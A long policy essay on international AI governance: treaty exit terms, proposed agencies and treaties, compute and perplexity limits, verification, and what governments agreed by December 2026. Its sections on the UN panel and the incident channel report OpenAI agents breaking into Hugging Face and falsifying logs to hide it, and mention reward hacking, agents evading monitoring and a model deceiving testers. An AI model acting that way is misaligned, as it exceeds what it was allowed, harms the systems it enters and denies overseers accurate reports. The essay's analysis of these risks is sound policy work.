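The argument for making treaties easy to leave is that more states will join, and promise more, if they can get out of one that turns out badly. If leaving is too hard, they may break the rules instead. The argument against is that members will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that the others will invest less in an agreement they expect to collapse. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* finds some truth in both arguments. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both. But states seldom leave treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004, only 3.5% had a member withdraw.

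Negotiators seem to adjust exit terms to the problem. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined 142 randomly chosen treaties. By Helfer's account, 60% had exit clauses, usually with six or 12 months' notice, but more than half of the security agreements had none. Notice periods tended to be longer where members had more reason to cheat. A limit on AI would create an unusually strong temptation to cheat, yet Finke's four months would be shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in the sample. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) argues that such details prevent abuse of exit clauses and so help agreements last. These patterns are only indirect evidence of what works, because they show what negotiators chose.

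Longer notice periods for withdrawal need not discourage states from joining an agreement. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) analysed 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because these protect members from sudden departures by others. However, few agreements had such periods, and states give up much less by signing an environmental treaty than by surrendering a lead in AI. States were also more likely to sign if they had accepted the same type of exit clause before, which is a modest argument for copying the wording of existing arms treaties.

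The United States and China may want different terms. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state that expects to grow stronger loses more by committing to today's terms, so it will demand either easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. China expects to close the gap in compute, so it would probably ask for one of these. The United States would then have to choose between giving China a larger share in return for a long commitment and accepting an agreement that China could leave once it had caught up.

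In Gan's example, a right to leave openly would do little harm, because an open race is worth only 1.0 to the state that leaves. The temptation is to break out secretly, which is worth 3.2. An exit clause lets a government that has changed its mind about the danger leave lawfully instead of cheating, and it gives the others a warning if inspectors stay until the notice period ends. It does not protect them against a government that builds a hidden project first and gives notice afterwards.

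## What institutions have been proposed?

Two surveys from 2023 describe the range of early proposals. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues described four models: a commission of experts that reports on risks, an organisation that sets and monitors standards, a partnership that spreads access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos found seven models in the literature: institutions that build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate national rules, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or distribute benefits.

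Both surveys sort institutions by function, but rivals are more likely to disagree about who votes, who may enter a data centre and what a violator loses. Five other designs are more detailed and address at least some of these questions.

### Chips and markets in return for oversight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national rules. Governments would require companies to report training runs above about 10^26 FLOP and to assess the risks beforehand. An International AI Agency would harmonise these rules, check that countries enforced them and help members share the benefits of AI. It would start with light checks, such as comparing companies' promises with their actions, and end with inspections of the largest data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for this body, took thirteen years to agree on its standard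 terms for inspections.

Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would penalize countries that did not meet the agency's standards by refusing to sell them large quantities of advanced chips. Stockpiling would not protect a country for long, because chips quickly become outdated. If the world's stock of compute kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, a country that got no new chips would have a third of its former share after one year and a ninth after two. The agreement would need only a few suppliers, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects them to join because they would not want a "compute haven" to undercut their regulation the way tax havens undercut taxes.

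The third body is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

Belfield leaves the agency's voting rules open and thinks it would probably consist of American allies, without China. The obstacles to Chinese membership are general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fear of spying. The scheme would therefore not coordinate the great powers at first, but it would give China a way to regain access to chips by meeting a published standard, which current American policy does not. However, the proposal builds on the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 order, which are no longer in force.

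In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related body, an International AI Organisation that would inspect governments instead of companies. It would certify that a country's laws and regulators met minimum standards for civilian AI, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee air safety. Certified countries would refuse imports that contained AI from uncertified countries or were made with it, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Belfield thinks the two bodies differ only in degree.

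Certification is less intrusive, because foreign inspectors don't have to enter a data centre. But it relies more on each national regulator's honesty and leaves out military projects, which worry rivals most. The import ban could also be hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with help from an uncertified model.

### A halt and a shared ceiling

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. Any state could join, but an Executive Council, initially the United States and China alone, would govern it by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general with a four-year term. Either Council member could veto its decisions, though the director-general could change a limit for thirty days in an emergency. The rules for new models depend on the size of the training run:

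- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

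These thresholds fit the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s running efficiently in 8-bit arithmetic would reach the lower threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one.

Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and place it in a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely to run existing models. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

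Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for this. They sketch a gradual approach in which governments first make joint declarations and track chips, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and only then add limits.

Plan A would let AI advance, but slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents it as a recommendation, in the form of a story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of its developers, Thomas Larsen, wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed co-author, gives the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

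1. In the late 2020s, Washington proposes a joint regime and Beijing accepts. The two take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to data centres that each side can audit.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them for research, above all on how to make AI safe.
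4. Around 2040, if they are confident that the systems share human aims, they give AI the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. In the story, work on superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Other countries would follow the rules as observers with little or no vote, in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

The two plans differ on delay. Scher and colleagues would halt for decades if necessary, because they doubt that anyone can make superintelligence safe quickly. Plan A would create models that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous to train, and rely on containing them. Its developers worry that a deal without benefits would collapse, and that hidden chips and better algorithms would eventually defeat it. Plan A's steady benefits would give both powers more reason to stay in the deal, but a containment failure could be catastrophic.

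Plan A also depends on finding nearly all the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of them and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. That looks optimistic for China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, and manufacturers' customer records won't show where they went. If Beijing hid all the smuggled chips, its secret share would be about twenty times what the plan allows for. Sending new chips to monitored sites would shrink that share without removing the hidden chips.

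In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly able to direct its industry as China can, and China as open to audit as the United States. Outside experts can tell a government what its companies are doing, but they can't give it the legal power to stop them. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Nationalisation might make it easier for a government to carry out a promise, but it would also make commercial data centres state secrets.

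### Many overlapping bodies

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper predicts that there will be no central authority. Separate institutions would handle tasks such as scientific assessment, standards, security and benefit sharing, each with its own members and rules. There would be no single limit, and a state outside one institution could still belong to others.

A set of separate institutions is the easiest design to start, because governments don't have to settle everything at once. But a government can choose the forum with the weakest requirements, and a state that breaks one institution's rules loses nothing in the others unless members link them. The design suits incident reports and testing standards much better than a cap on training.

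### What should an agreement limit?

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute because a developer can calculate a training run's FLOP in advance. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards comes too late if the model is already dangerous.

But compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the figure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Belfield's threshold would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models that year. A lower threshold would catch them but would be harder to verify.

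An agreement could instead limit installed chips, so that inspectors needn't work out what each chip is computing. At the extreme, states would destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject this option because the world would lose the use of today's AI, though their Council could cap yearly chip production. For China, a cap on chips would also lock in the American lead.

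The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure of a model is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

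Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N

and perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and its latest models are below 0.8.

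A perplexity limit has two advantages for a treaty. Unlike a FLOP limit, it accounts for better algorithms, because it measures the result of training rather than the compute used. Developers can also track the loss during training and stop before crossing the limit.

Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that the data are valuable but not that the measure is sufficient. Loss describes the first stage of training, called pretraining. Reinforcement learning can then make a model far more capable without changing that figure. Kaplan compared the loss with Anthropic's internal version of an index of overall capability, and IT之家 reports these results for OpenAI's models:

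| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, the more capable model. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the company's progress in that period.

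Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. thezvi points out that companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. A shared test would need text that no company had trained on. But thezvi also quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

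Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors based at the company. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build its successor. This combination gives a fuller picture, but rivals would find it harder to turn into a treaty limit. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate of how long a task one model could complete had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a treaty set the limit at 24 hours, that result could support a claim that the model was under the limit or over it. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The best scores on MMLU, a widely used exam for models, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025, and errors in the questions limit the achievable score to about 93%.

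The most workable choice is probably to limit compute and use capability tests to decide when to change the limit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would adjust the compute thresholds based on tests of the models that developers may still train. A perplexity limit could serve as a second check, but as a promise among American companies, it would not bind Chinese developers. Separately, Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

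### A member trains above the limit

If an informant tells one member that another has secretly trained a model several times larger than the rules allow, what happens next under most of the proposed designs depends on whether the violator is a great power.

| Design | If a middle power cheats | If the United States or China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Suppliers stop selling it advanced chips | Washington would have to cut off its own companies; China is already largely cut off |
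| Trager's certification | It loses its certificate and part of its trade | Others must give up American or Chinese products that use AI |
| Scher's treaty | The Council can order it to surrender chips and call for sanctions, or in the end recommend force | The accused can veto an inspection, so its rival must act alone |
| Plan A | It loses access to shared chips and models | The other side stops cooperating and resumes its own work |
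| Carnegie's overlapping bodies | It faces criticism, and perhaps penalties in one body | It faces criticism |

Under Belfield's design, the agency would report the violation and the suppliers would stop sales until the country complied. Its existing chips would keep working, so it could still finish and use the forbidden model. The threat works best against a state that plans to stay near the frontier for years, and does little to deter one that thinks a single model will be decisive. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to stop supplying the country that protects them.

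Certification has the same weakness in a different market. A small exporter might lose more from a trade ban than it gained from the model. But a country that banned American software and everything made with it would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the United States. Each importer would also prefer that another country impose the ban.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has the fastest timetable. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then orders an inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. A government that used all the time allowed could keep inspectors out for about six days, plus the time the Council took to decide. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, running at a third of their rated speed, would need about five weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could arrive in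 time. A site with 100,000 would reach that total in under nine hours and could perform 17 times as much computation in six days, so the treaty relies on inspectors already being at sites of that size.

The procedure breaks down if the accused state sits on the Council, because an inspection needs that state's consent. A formal finding that it had broken the treaty probably would too. The other power would still have its own intelligence, and the treaty would let it take "Protective Actions" without the Council's approval. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The treaty asks members not to treat measured actions of this kind as aggression, but a nuclear-armed state might still see a strike on its data centre that way.

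Plan A relies less on procedure. Auditors at the data centres would report violations, and each power could stop cooperating at once. The plan would also put each side's newest computers where the other could reach them, so a state that cheated would risk losing the hardware it needed for a race. This is the most believable penalty of the five, because a state can impose it without a vote and gains by doing so. With such a penalty, though, one false alarm could end the agreement.

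The overlapping institutions that Carnegie proposed would have no common response to a violation. A scientific panel might describe the violation, and a standards body might reject the model's safety tests. Any stronger response would depend on governments acting outside the institutions.

The proposals differ in what they need great powers to agree to, and when. Belfield's needs Washington to keep offering chips on fixed terms, and Trager's needs the largest markets to accept an outside body's judgment of their own laws. The proposals from Scher and colleagues and from the AI Futures Project need both powers to join at the start and keep agreeing afterwards. Carnegie's design can begin without either power, but for that reason it can't restrain them.

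### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" make three main objections, and Belfield answers all of them. One is that states agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already see frontier AI as a security problem and that tests of new models will show how serious it is. But governments can agree that AI matters for security and each conclude that they must have more of it.

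Another objection is that AI is software and, unlike uranium, can't be locked up. Belfield points out that training needs enormous physical sites and that the supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. This is a good answer for training but not for the finished model, which is easy to copy. Kaplan's figures weaken it even for training, since a capable model may no longer need the largest sites.

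Belfield rejects the charge that the IAEA itself has failed, and the agency's record is mixed. A more serious problem is that its compulsory inspections mostly spare the recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency that copied this model would inspect Brazil and the Emirates closely but largely exempt the United States and China. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement could look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia to resent it.

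Other critics fear the power such bodies would hold. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that gathers chips in a few places, monitors training runs and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is fair for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but for others the treaty adds surveillance now to prevent a danger that may never come.

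The proposed safeguards include multilateral control, but the draft treaty contains little of it. The two Council members could amend the treaty if they both agreed, and the change would bind every other member. The other members could make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its large clusters of AI chips.

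## What have governments set up so far?

None of the proposed agencies or treaties exists yet. By December 2026 governments had a UN panel of scientists, a UN forum and a new organisation in Shanghai. They had also signed two declarations, with most signatures coming from middle powers, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these measures limits which AI models anyone may train.

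### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The panel's support staff come from the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, but the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. The panel writes yearly reports and shorter briefs. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel can't study military AI, which worries rivals most.

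The panel depends on what others choose to publish. Its members wrote in July that existing safety tools often rely on limited test data from companies, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Their compute figures were also old. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes the report's American and Chinese shares of compute, which match Epoch AI's May 2025 count.

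The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It considers neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. It worries more that current training methods can give agents aims of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel concludes that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can control more capable agents, though it doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

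Experts disagree about this. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, thinks recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. A government that wants to dismiss the brief can therefore cite an eminent scientist.

The panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026. Chatham House doubts that either body can achieve much, because the UN generally can't overrule governments on technology and its texts tend to include only what the least willing member will accept. The UN is also short of money and cutting its spending, and even national bodies have small budgets compared with the industry's. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the major AI companies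 spend in a week.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A Secretary-General can't force governments to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will hold the post for most of that year.

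### Summits and declarations

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 have produced only non-binding texts. In Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to set red lines for AI risk and develop compatible guidelines for safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, which found the statement short on specifics. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration from the next summit, in Paris in 2025. Governments met again in New Delhi in February 2026.

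Finland and Norway launched a more ambitious text at the UN on 21 September 2026. In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests:

- Companies should test models before releasing them and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all regions have access to expertise.
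- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models pass certain capability thresholds.

The published list of signatories to the Call has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Several reports mistakenly count 22 countries. The Call remains open to others. The countries on the list include Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands, which controls a chokepoint in chipmaking. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are not on it.

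The Call's organisers deliberately didn't ask for a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The Call goes further than most official texts by mentioning verification, but only as something to explore.

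AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a world agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. The group's director argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement is a good answer to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which a company's agents did what would probably be a crime for a person, but it does nothing about a rival government's own project.

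On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), they promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also promised shutdown mechanisms. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

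The French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call is too weak. The text requires outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Governments had promised red lines in Seoul two and a half years earlier, so even governments willing to sign such texts have found it hard to agree on a numerical limit.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Gokce (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. The United States did not join.

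Unlike the declarations, WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation. Its stated aims are to advance cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI safe, fair and beneficial. These broad aims, as Gokce quotes them, would not let anyone inspect a data centre or stop a training run. WAICO might become a channel for Chinese models and training courses, which would be useful to members without frontier AI, but it could hardly restrain China, which proposed and hosts it.

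Membership of the two camps overlaps. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO, and two months later its president signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call. Joining every initiative is a sensible policy for a country that wants access to AI from both sides.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US-China talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations led by China's Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during consultations between 20 and 23 September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue at their Washington summit that week and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

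The two governments published almost identical sentences about this, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording, and kept writing "AI".

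Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the Chinese account said the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That could be the most important promise of the year, but no written statement after the talks included it, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

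| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | In writing | In writing |
| Channel for incidents | In writing | In writing |
| Next session | "By November" | "In November" |
| Using the term "super intelligence" | In writing, as agreed by both | "Respects" the US wording |
| AI always under human control | – | Xi's words in Washington; Chinese account of Shenzhen |
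| Humans in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's words | – |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's words, without details | – |

Only the first three rows are based on matching texts. The others could still matter, since leaders sometimes keep spoken promises, but neither side could prove that the other had broken one.

The two presidents also described their talks differently, and Trump's own account of China's position changed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the Washington summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Afterwards, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop America's progress and that the two hadn't spent much time on the subject. Either Trump misjudged China's position before the summit or he was speaking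 to different audiences, and both are reasons not to read much into any one remark.

### What the incident channel needs

InfoCom notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. Earlier talks had covered notice of incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), but neither government has published a definition of such incidents.

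Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments can tell each other about serious AI incidents, each must require its large AI companies to report them. The governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, he said, and each probably needs technical staff for the job, perhaps in its existing AI safety institute.

The Hugging Face breach shows why the domestic part is hard. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents got in, while Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 that coordinated with each other. The agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. A government that had to send a notice within hours might have passed on a company's honest but wrong account.

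The threshold would determine which incidents count. Triolo suggests giving notice whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The table shows how both thresholds would apply to two real incidents and two imagined ones.

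| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, a US company | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health portal | No | Probably not |
| A US company's agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its testers but never leaves the laboratory | No | No |

Neither threshold covers the last case, although governments might learn the most from it about the risk of losing control. They would also have little reason to report it. Suppose that admitting an accident does a government 2 units of harm through lost secrecy and prestige. If the accident hit the other country, there might be a 50% chance that the victim traces it and then a 10% chance that it mistakes it for a deliberate attack, which would do 100 units of harm. Silence would then do 5 units of harm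 on average, so the government should report. If the accident stayed inside a laboratory, the chance of discovery was 2% and the other numbers stayed the same, silence would do only 0.2 units of harm. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the channel would work best for accidents the other side would probably notice anyway.

Even that would be useful. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and a prompt notice could help the victim tell which one it faces. If an incident affected the control of nuclear weapons, she thinks both leaders should be told quickly. A notice from a distrusted rival proves little by itself, so the sender would need to include technical details that the victim could check. Those details might also reveal how a frontier system works, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the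 two sides protect such information.

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that, according to Bessent, later sessions of the dialogue could discuss how to respond to uncontrollable agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. These subjects are promising because both governments want the same result and neither would have to give up its own programme.

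### What each side says it wants

The US government accepts talks with China and voluntary promises from companies, but opposes global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global governance structure (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The day before, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). At home, the administration's main instrument is an accord that six companies signed in September. CNA describes its safety measures as voluntary and without formal enforcement, so it isn't the compulsory incident reporting that Triolo has in mind.

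The US administration had blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, but lifted the block in October. Shared testing therefore depends on American permission, even between close allies.

Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated this in September when asked whether China's dialogue with the US was enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose their technology. He also warned against exclusive blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models.

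Supporting a UN role commits China to little as long as the UN can't inspect anyone. Chatham House thinks that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. If both judgements are right, neither country is likely to accept binding limits, even though Beijing supports a UN role and Washington opposes one. Secure hardware that reveals only whether a state is complying might make verification acceptable to China, but it wouldn't give the United States a reason to bind its companies by treaty.

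The middle powers agree that there should be standards but disagree about which institution should set them. Stubb favours a new one, while Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sees the G7 and G20 as more focused forums. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. The European Commission's president signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call, but the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the EU's own AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

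The leading American developers have asked governments for more than most governments have offered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the Security Council to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI and called for safeguards. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026).

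So far the companies have signed only voluntary promises, partly because governments have offered them nothing else. This is therefore weak evidence that they are insincere. A better test will be whether they support a specific binding rule that would delay one of their own models.

### Five tasks, seven arrangements

The table sets the arrangements against the five tasks of coordination.

| Arrangement | Incidents | Testing standards | Sharing access | Joint development | Limits | Both great powers? | Binding? |
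|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Studies them | Reviews the evidence | – | – | – | Both are UN members | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion | Discussion | Discussion | – | – | Open to both | No |
| Summits since 2023 | – | Promised | Discussion | – | Red lines promised, not set | At some | No |
| WAICO | – | – | A general aim | – | – | China only | Founding agreement only |
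| Call for Control | Requested | Requested | Requested | – | Thresholds for calling meetings | Neither | No |
| Paris Call | Promised | Promised in part | – | – | – | Neither | No |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Agreed, not yet defined | – | – | – | – | Both | No |

Governments have concentrated on the least burdensome tasks, as the theory would predict. The only specific commitment that includes both great powers concerns incidents, the least burdensome task of all. The Finnish-Norwegian Call has the broadest scope but includes neither power.

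### Does a two-power deal lead to a wider one?

In nuclear arms control, the superpowers brought most of the world into the Non-Proliferation Treaty but limited their own arsenals through bilateral agreements. They needed other states' consent to stop proliferation, but not to cap their own missiles.

AI incidents, like proliferation, can involve countries other than the two great powers. The agent that entered the Australian health portal came from an American company and harmed neither great power, so Australia would have learned nothing from a channel between Washington and Beijing. An agent that copies itself abroad could end up in any country with enough chips, so the two powers would have a practical reason to include others. By contrast, the United States and China could start a cap on frontier training without anyone else, because they hold most of the compute.

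Widening the channel would be easy if the two published their threshold and the format of a notice, because others could then adopt the same format. The signatories of the Paris Call already need one for the warnings they have promised to share, and the international registry of serious incidents that about 400 scientists asked for in October could use it too. But publishing these rules would reduce the secrecy that Triolo thinks would keep the channel going. The two could compromise by publishing the rules and keeping the notices confidential.

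There is also a risk that Washington will cite the bilateral channel as a reason to refuse when other states ask for more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Sisson is more hopeful and thinks later agreements could build on even a modest one. Past experience slightly favours McGuire's view. The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed.

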